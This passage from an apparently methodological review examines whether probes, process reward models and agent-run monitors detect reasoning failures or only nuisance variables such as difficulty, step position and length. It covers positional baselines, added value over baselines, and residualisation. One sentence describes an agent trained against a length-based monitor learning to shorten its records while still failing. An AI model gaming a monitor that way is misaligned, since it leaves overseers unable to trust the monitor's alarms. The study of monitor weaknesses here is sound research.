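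The probe was also used to choose among 12 traces for each problem. With the smaller model, it chose a correct trace 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With the larger model, the probe scored 70%, a random choice 72% and a majority vote 75%. Because all 12 traces are for the same problem, the problem's difficulty can't help the probe choose among them. A probe that mostly separated easy problems from hard ones would therefore do about as well as chance, and this one did little better.

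Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, avoided the difficulty problem by planting the errors themselves. They generated 500 multi-step arithmetic problems from 12 templates and made copies in which one earlier result was wrong, giving 1,400 traces in total. They used five types of error, such as adding one to the right value or multiplying it by ten. The clean and corrupted versions of a problem ask the same question, so a probe cannot separate them by difficulty.

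Probes on four models, one of them in two modes, detected the corrupted versions with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.994. As a further check, the team kept all versions of each problem together in either the training or the test data. The AUROC moved by at most 0.003, to between 0.992 and 0.998, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.006 across splits. They also trained on four error types and tested on the fifth, and the lowest score was 0.916.

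These checks make it unlikely that the probes memorised particular problems or a single type of error, but they do not rule out simpler clues in the text. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units, magnitude and length correlate with the label by construction. A probe on the average of the token embeddings, the network's raw input, reached about 0.91, which suggests that these correlations could matter a lot. At that point the network has not yet related any token to another, so the average reflects only which tokens the text contains, and a simple word-count classifier might do as well. The paper compares its probes with measures of the model's uncertainty about its own output, which would not show whether such a classifier matches them.

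The probes also performed at about chance when predicting whether a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Even a detector that has learned to recognize errors in the context may not have learned to predict whether the run will fail.

### The detector learned an artefact

One reason to distrust a high score is that the loss function does not favour the intended concept over a nuisance variable that predicts the label equally well. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* proves a version of this for probes trained on the trace's final label at every step. The best such probe can use reasoning quality, problem difficulty and trace length.

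The same paper reports two probes, trained on the same activations, that gave opposite rankings of wrong traces. Some wrong traces are recoverable, meaning that new continuations from every tested point can still reach the right answer, while others become unrecoverable partway through. The probe trained on final answers scored the unrecoverable trace higher in 76% of comparisons, and the probe trained partly on rollout success rates did so in 40%. The probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Even so, a ranking that reverses with the training set-up is poor evidence that the model has one definite assessment for a probe to read.

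Problem difficulty is the most likely explanation when a signal appears early. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports an AUROC of 0.84 from activations after only four tokens of reasoning and interprets this as a sign of internal self-assessment. The data were 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems, of which the model solved 85.1% and 32.1%. With those solve rates, ranking every easy problem above every hard one gives an AUROC of 0.77 without using any of the reasoning.

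David's probe also scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, so it used more than the distinction between easy and hard. But each group still covers two difficulty levels and many topics, and Bulut found that a closely matched probe on another model fell to chance when comparing attempts at the same problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), however, reports that activations early in the reasoning could separate two answers to the same question, even though they added little to a baseline that included difficulty.

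A benchmark can hide an artefact if its labels follow the same convention as the training data. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and found that only 66 contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the others the agent gave up, so no single step caused the failure, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up, near the end. A detector trained on such labels could learn to pick late steps and would score well on any benchmark that follows the convention.

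### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a detector on data it has not seen. In cross-validation, they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. This measures how well the detector handles new items from the same source. But if annotators stopped at the first error throughout the dataset, every part will contain solutions in which the wrong step comes last. A detector that learned "last step" will do as well on the held-out part as on the rest.

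If every trace in the PRM800K subset that Ye and colleagues used ends at its first error, the last-step rule is right on 98% of the steps, so a perfect mistake detector could beat it by only about 2 percentage points. More test data from the same source would make the estimate of that gap more precise but would not widen the gap.

Holding out whole problems, as Goel and colleagues did, stops a detector from scoring well by remembering them, but the detector can still score well by using a pattern shared across problems. Their 12 templates would still have appeared in both the training and test data, just as holding out patients in the pneumonia study would have left both hospitals in both sets.

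Difficulty also survives this kind of split, because new problems differ in difficulty too. Bulut explains why with a formula. Some of the pairs that AUROC compares come from the same problem and others from different problems, so

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems),

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. If the dataset has one trace per problem, as David's does, λ is zero, and the score contains no comparison in which difficulty is held fixed.

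Having several traces per problem does not help much if the evaluation pools them across problems. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems five times each and always gets three attempts right and two wrong. This gives 300 × 200 = 60,000 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt, of which 100 × 3 × 2 = 600 share a problem, so λ is 0.01. If the detector went from guessing on those 600 pairs to ranking them all correctly, the pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.005.

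Bulut also measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct, using 192,315 public answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. He scored each answer by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the question or the trace. The probe studies he reviews report AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

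### Accurate prediction is enough

A developer with time to read 50 of 1,000 agent runs wants the 50 most likely to have failed. If failed runs tend to be longer, ignoring length means missing failures. On this view, the developer can use any stable pattern, and why the score works is a separate research question.

Some who warn about artefacts accept part of this. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using monitors to rank runs for human review, but not to replace that review, because most alarms are false when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor catches half of them while flagging 10% of the good runs. It raises 108 alarms, of which 10 are real. Reviewing the flagged runs is still a better use of time than reading runs at random, since about 9% of them have failed, compared with 2% overall. Bulut likewise sees a use for difficulty signals in routing, which could mean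 sending hard problems to a stronger model.

The savings from early stopping are the same whether the probe detects correctness or something correlated with it. At one threshold, Zhang and colleagues' probe cut the text the model generated by about 24%, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%.

Position can also be legitimate evidence. In the earlier example of eight-step traces with a 10% chance of a new error at each step, the detector must judge whether the trace so far contains an error. Suppose the text is reassuring, meaning it is half as likely to appear when there is an error as when there is none. This text lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 5% at step 1, and from 57% to about 40% at step 8. A detector that gave both prefixes the same score because their texts were equally reassuring would ignore the information that position provides.

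This reading depends on two conditions. One is that the detector keeps working on data from the same source, and even small changes can stop it from working. In the customer-service runs, ranking by transcript length gave an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer, but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. Naagarajan and Streif also tested a monitor that compares a run's text with that of successful runs. When they changed the language model that played the customer, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547. "Same source" therefore has to cover the task, the agent, and the people or programs the agent talks to.

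The other condition is that nobody optimises against the score, because doing so can lead to reward hacking. An agent trained to avoid alarms from a monitor that relies on length can learn to write shorter records while still failing just as often.

Even when both conditions hold, the score supports only the use that someone has tested. A monitor that ranks whole runs well can help a reviewer choose which run to open, but its high score for step 7 is not evidence that step 7 contains the mistake.

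### Questions that separate the readings

Four questions can distinguish a detector that learned the concept from one that learned only a nuisance variable.

| Question | Concept learned | Only the nuisance variable learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the detector beat a content-blind rule, which uses only nuisance variables? | Yes, unless the rule is already nearly perfect | No |
| Does its signal survive after the nuisance variable is removed statistically? | At least partly | No |
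| Can it rank items that share a nuisance value, such as two steps at the same position? | Yes | No, its AUROC is about 0.5 |
| Does its score move when only the nuisance variable changes? | Little or not at all | Yes |

Many detectors probably fall between the two columns. A PRM that recognises some arithmetic mistakes but also marks down late steps would beat a content-blind rule, and would still change its score for a sound step moved to the end. The probe studies above answer only some of these questions. Zhang and colleagues compared their probe with a fixed chunk count, and Yuan and colleagues compared traces on the same problem, but neither team changed a nuisance variable while keeping the reasoning the same.

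Which reading is correct matters even to someone who only wants predictions. If a rule that counts steps ranks runs as well as the detector does, the rule can replace the detector and use less compute. If changing only a run's length changes the score, an agent trained on that score can easily raise it by making its runs longer or shorter.

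## Comparison with rules that read no content

The easiest way to put a detector's score in context is to compare it with the score of a rule that ignores content, such as one that uses only a step's position or the text's length. Suppose a monitor correctly identifies the faulty step in 60% of failed runs, but always choosing the last step would be correct in 55% of them. Reading the runs then improves accuracy by 5 percentage points. The comparison takes little work because it needs only the labels and the length of each run.

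Weather forecasters have long reported their accuracy as a gain over a simple reference forecast. In a place where 95% of days are dry, a forecaster who is right 95% of the time has shown no skill, since predicting "dry" every day would do as well.

The best-known precedent in machine learning comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task should require both sentences, but the people who write the hypotheses can leave clues in them. If they often write contradictions by adding "not", for example, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can guess the label. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues studied such clues in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), and hypothesis-only classifiers became a common baseline. Naagarajan and Streif apply the same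 reasoning to agent monitors, where the clue is the position of the label instead of the wording of the input.

### Always naming the last step

Their dataset, SILENT-Bench, contains the airline and retail runs described earlier. A run succeeds if the customer database ends in the right state. The decisive step of a failed run is the one after which the correct database changes could no longer produce the required result. They found this step by replaying the run and checking at each point whether those changes would still work.

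Only 66 of the 596 failures have such a step. In the rest, the label by convention marks the point where the agent gave up. In one airline run, the agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation. The label went to the transfer, which was the last of four steps.

Because so many labels fall at the end, a rule that always names the last step is right 96% of the time on retail runs by an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent, 88% on airline runs by the same agent, and 67% on airline runs by a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent. On airline runs by other agents, it is right only 41% of the time for Gemma and 15% for Qwen.

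To see how much of this comes from the convention, Naagarajan and Streif rescored the positional rules on failures with a confirmed decisive step. The best rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. This weakly supports their view that the rule succeeds because of how the labels were written. The test used 38 runs from the five smaller sets above, not the 66 confirmed failures, and the 95% interval is 29% to 61%. Many of these runs must also be very short, since random guessing did so well, and every rule is right on a one-step run.

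Short runs also explain part of the 88% figure, since 14 of those 34 failed runs have only one step. Naagarajan and Streif say that the success of positional rules rises with the share of failures without a confirmed step, but their airline data fit this poorly. The last-step rule did far better on the small Llama agent's runs than on Qwen's, even though replay confirmed a step in 35% of the Llama agent's failures and only 26% of Qwen's.

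### Positional lift

Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction for any benchmark that publishes the labelled step of each run. It has four steps:

1. For each run of n steps, numbered from 0, score three rules, which name step 0, step round((n − 1)/2) and step n − 1. Also compute the accuracy of a random guess, which is the average of 1/n.
2. Choose the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this over many random splits and take the average.
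3. Subtract the accuracy of the best rule from that of the method f under test. The difference is the positional lift, **L = Acc(f) − A_pos**. Report it with a confidence interval and a permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a gap.
4. If the report covers several methods or datasets, adjust for the number of tests, and credit a method only if its lift remains positive after the adjustment.

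Splitting the runs matters because, on a small dataset, the best of three rules owes part of its score to luck. On the 47 failed Qwen runs, the last-step rule scores 0.15 when researchers choose and score it on the same runs. When they choose the rule on separate runs, the average score falls to 0.11, and the best method's lift rises from +0.17 to +0.22. This was the largest change in the main comparison, and no lift changed sign.

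The table gives the simpler version of the lift, without splitting. "Best method" is the most accurate of the methods that read the runs. These methods include a monitor of the agent's activations and a GPT-4o judge.

| Failed runs | Number | Last-step rule | Best method | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail, Llama 8B | 110 | 0.96 | 0.12 | −0.85 |
| Airline, Llama 8B | 34 | 0.88 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
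| Airline, Llama 70B | 39 | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Airline, Gemma 27B | 27 | 0.41 | 0.44 | +0.04 |
| Airline, Qwen 7B | 47 | 0.15 | 0.32 | +0.17 |

Neither positive lift is significant after adjusting for multiple tests. A positive lift shows that a method used something beyond the three positions, but a method can use the content and still have a negative lift. On the retail runs, even a perfect method could gain only 4 points.

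A judge may also apply a different definition of "decisive" from the one behind the label. GPT-4o tended to pick an early root cause, while the label marks the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.85 on the small Llama agent's airline runs and from 0.05 to 0.31 on the larger agent's. Much of its original deficit came from the mismatch in definitions, though it still trailed the last-step rule on both sets of runs.

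### Methods that keep an advantage

Of the 30 method-baseline pairings in the full audit, six showed a lift that remained after the adjustment. All six involved language models judging mathematical solutions on ProcessBench, where the positional rules do little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, found the first error in 52% of faulty grade-school solutions, compared with 19% for the best positional rule. The adjustment therefore does not remove the lift when a method reads the steps.

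Naagarajan and Streif also checked published results on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, with the mistaken step marked in each. RAFFLES, AgenTracer, CORRECT and CHIEF are systems for finding that step. The specialist models are not public, so the comparison uses their published accuracies and allows for sampling error in both the system's accuracy and the positional rule's. The table shows each system's accuracy and whether it exceeds that of the best positional rule.

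| System | Algorithm-generated runs (rule: 0.159) | Hand-crafted runs (rule: 0.121) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAFFLES | 0.516, clears | 0.276, clears |
| AgenTracer-8B, given the task's answer | 0.429, clears | – |
| AgenTracer-8B, without the answer | 0.373, clears | – |
| AgenTracer-8B, version unspecified | – | 0.207, does not clear |
| CORRECT | 0.381, clears | 0.172, does not clear |
| CHIEF | – | 0.293, clears |
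| Best original Who&When result | 0.254, does not clear | 0.086, does not clear |

Whether a method beats rules that read no content depends on which rules it is compared with. On the algorithm-generated runs, always naming the second step scores 0.260 on held-out data, well above the three standard rules. The best original result is lower, at 0.254, and including this rule shrinks the GPT-4o judge's lift from +0.14 to +0.04. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT remain well ahead. Researchers who test only the first, middle and last steps can therefore credit a method with skill when a slightly better rule that reads no content would score as well.

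### Detecting that a run failed

For monitors that score whole runs, the natural content-blind rules are step count and transcript length. Naagarajan and Streif compared these with a monitor that needs no labelled failures. It measures how far the agent's activations just before each action are from the average activations in successful runs, and the largest distance is the run's score. They tested it on 596 failed runs and 64 successful ones, leaving each successful run out of the average when scoring it.

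| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Judging model | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The text embedding monitor, mentioned earlier, compares a run's text with that of successful runs. The judging model estimates the probability of failure from the transcript. It performed no better than chance, perhaps because success depends on the database, and a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

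The monitor beats transcript length by 0.147 and the text embedding by 0.236, and both gaps are statistically significant. But step count is a stronger rule than transcript length, and the paper reports no significance test against it. The monitor beats step count by 0.071 overall but by only 0.014 on airline runs, so most of its advantage comes from retail.

Taking the largest distance also gives longer runs more chances of a high score, even if the activations at each step contain no information about length. Some of the monitor's performance appears to come from length, since its AUROC falls to 0.679 after a statistical correction for length. The monitor also does poorly on failures that leave no obvious trace. It scored 0.624 on runs without any tool error, which came from a somewhat different collection.

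The monitor's advantage is less consistent on other tasks. Naagarajan and Streif ran seven further tests on arithmetic and financial questions, where a failure is a wrong answer. The monitor beat transcript length in four, tied in one and lost in two. The larger loss, 0.65 against 0.76, came from a set of only 100 runs.

### Finding where a reasoning trace becomes unrecoverable

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the rule to beat is based on trace length. The researchers generated 144,000 traces of hard mathematics problems with each of two Qwen3 models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B). They then used rollouts from points along each wrong trace to estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer, and sorted the wrong traces into three types:

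- In a capability gap, the chance is never above 10%, even before the first step.
- In a near miss, it is still above 10% at the last point tested.
- In a PIT, the paper's name for the remaining type, it starts out recoverable but drops to 10% or below partway through and stays there.

Let V_t be the chance of success from step t, and let V*_t be the highest value of V at step t or any later step. The PIT step is the first t at which V*_t ≤ 0.1. Suppose the share of successful continuations is 6/8 before the trace begins, then 5/8, 0/8, 3/8, 0/8 and 0/8 after steps 1 to 5. The PIT step is step 4. Step 2 does not qualify, even though every continuation from it failed, because three of the eight continuations from step 3 succeeded.

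The PIT step usually comes late in a trace, at a median position of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The length rule uses this pattern. For a trace of L steps, it predicts step round(f × (L − 1)), where the researchers choose the fraction f on other problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, it predicts step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the labelled one.

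They compared this rule with a pointer probe, a small network that takes activations from every step of a finished trace and picks one step. On 2,289 held-out PITs from the 4B model, the probe scored 0.463 on average and the rule scored 0.469. Across ten training runs with different random seeds and settings, the probe never scored higher than the rule. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the results suggest that the probe matched the rule. At 8B, they tested only a different probe, trained to predict the success rate of continuations. It scored 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the length rule.

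The pointer probe and the trace-length rule are equally accurate, but this does not show that the probe learned only trace length. In each training run, exactly one of the two found the PIT step in 32% to 37% of traces, and the probe and the rule each accounted for about half of these cases. This would never happen with identical predictors, and would happen in about half of traces if the predictors had the same accuracies but unrelated successes. The probe and the rule therefore succeed on the same traces more often than unrelated predictors would, but they are not the same predictor.

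Some of the disagreement may be random variation between training runs. Averaging the probes from five runs reduces that variation. The averaged probe beat the rule by 0.026 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.050) under one training setting and by 0.017 under the other, though the smaller gain could be chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes use some information beyond length.

Two technical problems may also have limited the probes' performance. Because of an extraction error, the activations used for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the traces. The PIT labels are based on few continuations, and two sets of labels for the same 815 PIT traces differed on the failure type of 84. Nobody knows how high a perfect detector could score against such labels.

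### A preset margin and a strong baseline

Before evaluating their probes, the researchers decided that a probe had to beat the strongest baseline without activations by at least 0.05 AUROC, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Setting this threshold in advance prevents a team from presenting any small gain as evidence that activations matter.

The confidence probe, the final-answer probe described earlier, did not meet the margin. Its AUROC of 0.81 was only slightly above the text classifier's 0.78 at 4B and 0.77 at 8B. The classifier's eleven features include how often the model checks its work, so they are not fully content-blind, but they do not require following the mathematics.

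Whether the probe cleared the margin depended on the type of baseline classifier. The 0.78 and 0.77 come from boosted decision trees, which can combine features flexibly. A logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, scored 0.755 and 0.738 on the same eleven features. The probe beat the trees by just under 0.04, but it would have beaten the logistic regression by 0.06 to 0.07, enough to clear the margin.

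Only one classifier met the required margin over the baselines, and it did so for only one of the two models. It uses transcoder activations, which are a sparse approximation of part of the network's computation, to tell whether a failed problem was a capability gap or a PIT. At 8B it scored an AUROC of 0.721, which was 0.055 above the strongest of twelve baselines built from information such as the question's text, its difficulty and the length of the trace. At 4B the advantage was 0.049, which narrowly missed the margin. The difference between these two results is too small to mean much, since reordering the rows of the data changed a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01. After the researchers removed problems with doubtful labels, the advantage grew to 0.083 at 8B and 0.065 at 4B.

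### Adding the detector to the baseline

The difference in AUROC between a detector and a baseline doesn't show whether the two would do better together, because a detector with a lower AUROC than the baseline can still improve it. The confidence probe beat the text features by less than 0.04, and adding the probe's score to those features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041.

This happened in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In each run, an agent read a report of an unfixed software bug and wrote a test that should fail until the bug is fixed. The researchers collected 1,255 runs on 158 tasks and judged each test against material that the agents and the judging models did not normally see. A good test had to fail on the buggy code, pass after the real fix, give the same result when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change. Of the tests, 208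 (17%) met these conditions.

A developer already knows two things without any process score. One is the terminal status, meaning whether the test runs and whether it fails on the buggy code. The other is the cost in tokens, time and turns. Yan and colleagues therefore measured

Δ(S) = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C),

where E is whether the test is good, T is the terminal status, C is the cost, S is the score that a judging model gives the agent's work, and m is the AUROC of a logistic regression using the listed variables. They fitted each regression on six code repositories and tested it on the seventh.

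Status and cost together reached an AUROC of 0.826. The largest judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.728 alone, a lift of −0.098 by simple subtraction. But adding its score to status and cost raised the AUROC to 0.876, a gain of 0.050 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.095). Four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added between 0.014 and 0.023, and none of those gains was distinguishable from zero. Gemma-3-27B, from another model family, added 0.049, while smaller Gemma models added almost nothing. Judge size seems to matter, but 91% of the good tests came from two repositories, so the pattern may not hold widely.

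When the researchers added eight counts to the baseline, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, the judge's contribution to AUROC fell from 0.050 to 0.020. They conclude that counting can recover most of the judge's original contribution, but their figures support this only weakly. The counts raised the baseline's AUROC only from 0.826 to 0.827. If they captured most of the same information as the judge's score, they should have raised it closer to 0.876, the AUROC of the baseline with the judge's score added. The judge's contribution shrank mainly because adding the counts to the model with the judge's score lowered its AUROC from 0.876 to 0.847. The counts probably made the regression transfer less well to new repositories.

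How much a detector adds also depends on how much the baseline leaves unexplained. For runs by the 4B agent, the baseline of status and cost reached 0.652, and the judge added 0.110. For the 14B agent, the baseline reached 0.836, and the same judge added 0.012, which could be chance. A single figure for what a detector adds is an average over the runs tested, so it would change with a different mix of agents.

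The method also shows when a judge's score rises because of information already in the baseline. When the researchers gave the judge the terminal status, its standalone AUROC rose from 0.728 to 0.831, but its contribution beyond status and cost rose only from 0.050 to 0.056, because the baseline already included that status.

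## Removing a nuisance variable by residualisation

Residualisation is another way to test whether a detector picks up anything beyond a nuisance variable. Researchers subtract the part of the detector's score that the nuisance variable can predict and test what is left. For example, if a monitor tends to give long agent runs high failure scores, they can estimate the typical score for each length and subtract it from each run's actual score. If the monitor responds only to length, the remainders will be noise. If it also recognises failures, failed runs will tend to have higher remainders than successful ones. Neuroimaging researchers use this method on brain scans and call it confound regression.

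### Correcting the score or the activations

One version corrects the detector's finished score s. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts the score from the nuisance variable z,

s = a + bz + e,

and keeps the residual, e = s − a − bz, which is the part of the score that the line does not explain. The AUROC of e then shows how well the detector ranks items without the help of z.

The table applies this to the five steps from the earlier AUROC example, where a high score means the step is probably wrong. Detector 1 is the one from that example. Detector 2, which is also invented, gives later steps higher scores too, but it detects the mistake in step C.

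| Step | Label | Position | Detector 1 score | Residual | Detector 2 score | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | wrong | 6 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| B | correct | 5 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.5 | −0.21 |
| C | wrong | 4 | 0.4 | −0.15 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| D | correct | 2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| E | correct | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

For detector 1, the line is s = 0.02 + 0.134 × position. It predicts 0.82 for step A, which leaves a residual of 0.08. The AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.50, because A now ranks above all three correct steps and C ranks below them all. Detector 2 has an AUROC of 1 before and after the correction, even though its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with position. (Five items are far too few for a real test, which would also fit the line on separate data.)

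The other version corrects the activations before anyone trains a probe on them. Each activation coordinate gets its own line, and the researcher trains a new probe on the residuals. If H holds the activations, with one row per item, and C holds a column of ones and a column for each nuisance variable, the least-squares solution is

B = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀH, with residuals R = H − CB.

Correcting the score shows whether an existing detector uses anything beyond z, while correcting the activations shows whether a new probe could predict the label without z. Even if the new probe does well, the existing detector may still rely on z.

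### Keeping test data out of the regression

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans while removing the effect of brain size. Brain size had a correlation of about 0.6 with gender. When they fitted the regression to all participants at once, the classifier often did significantly worse than guessing. This disappeared when they fitted the regression on the training data in each round of cross-validation and applied the same coefficients to the test data:

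R_test = H_test − C_test B_train.

The reason is easiest to see when z matches the label exactly. The regression then subtracts each class's average activation, so the residuals within a class must sum to zero. If eight of ten positive items are in the training data and their residuals average 0.1, the two in the test data must average −0.4. Likewise, if the negative training items average below zero, the negative test items must average above it. A probe trained on these residuals learns that positive items have higher values, but in the test data they have lower values. In simulations by Snoek and colleagues, the bias grew with the number of features and with the correlation between the nuisance variable and the label. Probes on language models often use thousands of activation coordinates, so they could be badly affected.

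*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also compared the two approaches on brain scans. Fitting the regression only on training data gave performance estimates closer to those on new data.

### A probe for types of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used residualisation to challenge the claim that language models represent different types of reasoning separately. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks:

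- LogiQA 2.0 represents deduction, which applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion. Its questions have four options.
- ARC-Challenge contains science questions and represents induction, or generalising from observed patterns. It also has four options.
- αNLI represents abduction. The model reads two observations and picks whichever of two hypotheses explains them better.

Each question's label was the benchmark it came from. The researchers ran the questions through Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, with its thinking mode off. It answered 86% correctly. They recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a linear probe for each layer to predict the type of reasoning. At layer 32, the probe was 100% accurate in cross-validation, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

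A second probe, trained to predict the source benchmark, also reached 100%. When the researchers kept only the four-option questions, a probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. They report that the number of options alone predicts the type of reasoning 33.3% of the time, but this figure looks wrong, because labelling every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive would be right on 500 of the 750 questions, or 66.7%.

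For the main test, they regressed the layer-32 activations on the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. Probes trained on the residuals were about 33.5% accurate, whether predicting the type of reasoning or the source.

Two further experiments did not use the residuals. In one, the team compared each written answer with descriptions of the three types of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. In the other, they tried to steer the model on questions it had got wrong. They added the difference between the average activations for two types of reasoning to the model's activations, and it then answered 40.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.7% when they added random vectors of the same size. The p-value of 0.286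 corresponds to 5 of the 20 random directions doing at least as well, since (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that task format explains the probe's entire success, and that the model probably uses much the same strategy for all three types of question.

### When the nuisance variable is the label

The drop to chance would have happened whatever the model represented, so it does not support that conclusion. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so regressing out the source also subtracts the average activation for each type of reasoning. All three types then have the same average on every coordinate, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use.

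If one coordinate in Qwen3-14B equalled 1 whenever the model reasoned deductively and 0 otherwise, it would be about as clear a representation of deduction as we could find. But its average would be 1 on LogiQA and 0 on the other two benchmarks, so residualisation would set it to 0 everywhere. Residualisation would also remove a coordinate that responded only to the layout of LogiQA questions. The regression can't separate these two cases because the nuisance variable and the label are perfectly collinear, meaning that each determines the other. The 33.5% for source is therefore not a second piece of evidence, since both probes had the same labels under different names.

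The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that removing source may also remove genuine signal, and it leaves a regression on only option count and response length for future work. The probe's near-perfect accuracy on four-option questions already shows that it can succeed without using option count.

The steering experiment adds little evidence. It used at most 15 questions, so the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% amounts to about one question. A model could also represent the type of reasoning even if steering that representation doesn't improve its accuracy.

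The comparison with descriptions, however, arguably suggests that the model adapts its strategy. According to the paper, agreement significantly above chance would indicate this. Observed agreement was 42.5%, and guessing would rarely produce more than 37% if all 750 answers counted. But the benchmarks also differ in topic and wording, which could make answers resemble one description more than another even if the reasoning were the same.

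The study still shows, without any regression, that a probe accuracy of 100% is not evidence of separate reasoning types when a probe for the source benchmark would have to score the same. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* nevertheless cites it for the stronger claim that format variables account for the probe's accuracy. To test that claim, researchers would need several types of reasoning within one benchmark, in the same format, and Sahoo and colleagues recommend building such data. Removing the effect of source would then leave the differences between types of reasoning within each benchmark.

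### Partial overlap and over-adjustment

Most nuisance variables overlap with the concept only partly, and residualisation then removes part of the concept. Let an activation be h = αc + βz + noise, where c is the concept. A regression of h on z alone gives the slope

β + α × cov(c, z) / var(z),

because z also gets credit for whatever it predicts about c. Subtracting the fitted line leaves only the part of c that z cannot predict linearly. This part has a share 1 − r² of the concept's original variance, where r is the correlation between c and z. If r is 0.5, 75% remains. If r is 0.9, 19% remains, and if r is 1, nothing does.

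Step labels can come close to that limit. If we again assume that every trace ends at its first error, being the last step has a correlation of 0.92 with being wrong in the PRM800K subset that Ye and colleagues used. Removing "last step" by regression would leave about 16% of the variance in the error labels, so even a good mistake detector could look weak afterwards.

Snoek and colleagues call the variance that the target shares with the nuisance variable "confounded signal" and the rest "true signal". These names can mislead, because confounded signal may include real effects of the concept. A failing agent might repeat searches and retry failed calls, which makes its run longer. A monitor that detects this behaviour has learned something about failure, but correcting for length will remove some of what it learned, a problem called over-adjustment.

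Researchers can reduce over-adjustment by estimating the effect of z within each class. The concept does not vary within a class, so the slope there reflects β alone. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used a related method on probes that tell surgeons' biographies from nurses'. Gender matched the occupational stereotype in 90% of the training data. Klein estimated how activations differed by gender within each occupation, removed those differences and trained a new probe. When a language model changed only the gender words in test biographies, the original probe's score moved by 22% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses, and the new probe's score moved by 7%. In a similar experiment on product reviews, where the nuisance variable was first-person wording, the method reduced the shift from 17% to 7%. The AUROC barely changed in either experiment.

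Klein's results suggest that most of a nuisance variable can be removed with little loss of accuracy, even when the variable correlates strongly with the label. But 7% remained, and the method cannot separate source from reasoning type in the reasoning study, because source did not vary within any type. Snoek and colleagues also reject regressions estimated on a single class, because such regressions do not show which source of information drives the classifier.

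### Reading a partial drop

When a score falls but stays above chance, the detector uses something besides the linear effect of z. What else it uses remains open.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe to predict, from the prompt alone, whether a model's code would pass its tests, and it reached an AUROC of 0.881. Removing prompt length from every activation coordinate lowered this only to 0.842. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, and more flexible models of prompt length also scored well below the probe. The researchers chose the layer and the probe's settings using only training data, and averaged the results over 50 splits of the data.

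This is good evidence that the probe uses more than prompt length, but not that it recognises correct code, because the model had not yet written any code when the researchers recorded the activations. The probe may instead predict how hard the problem is for the model, and removing prompt length would not remove difficulty.

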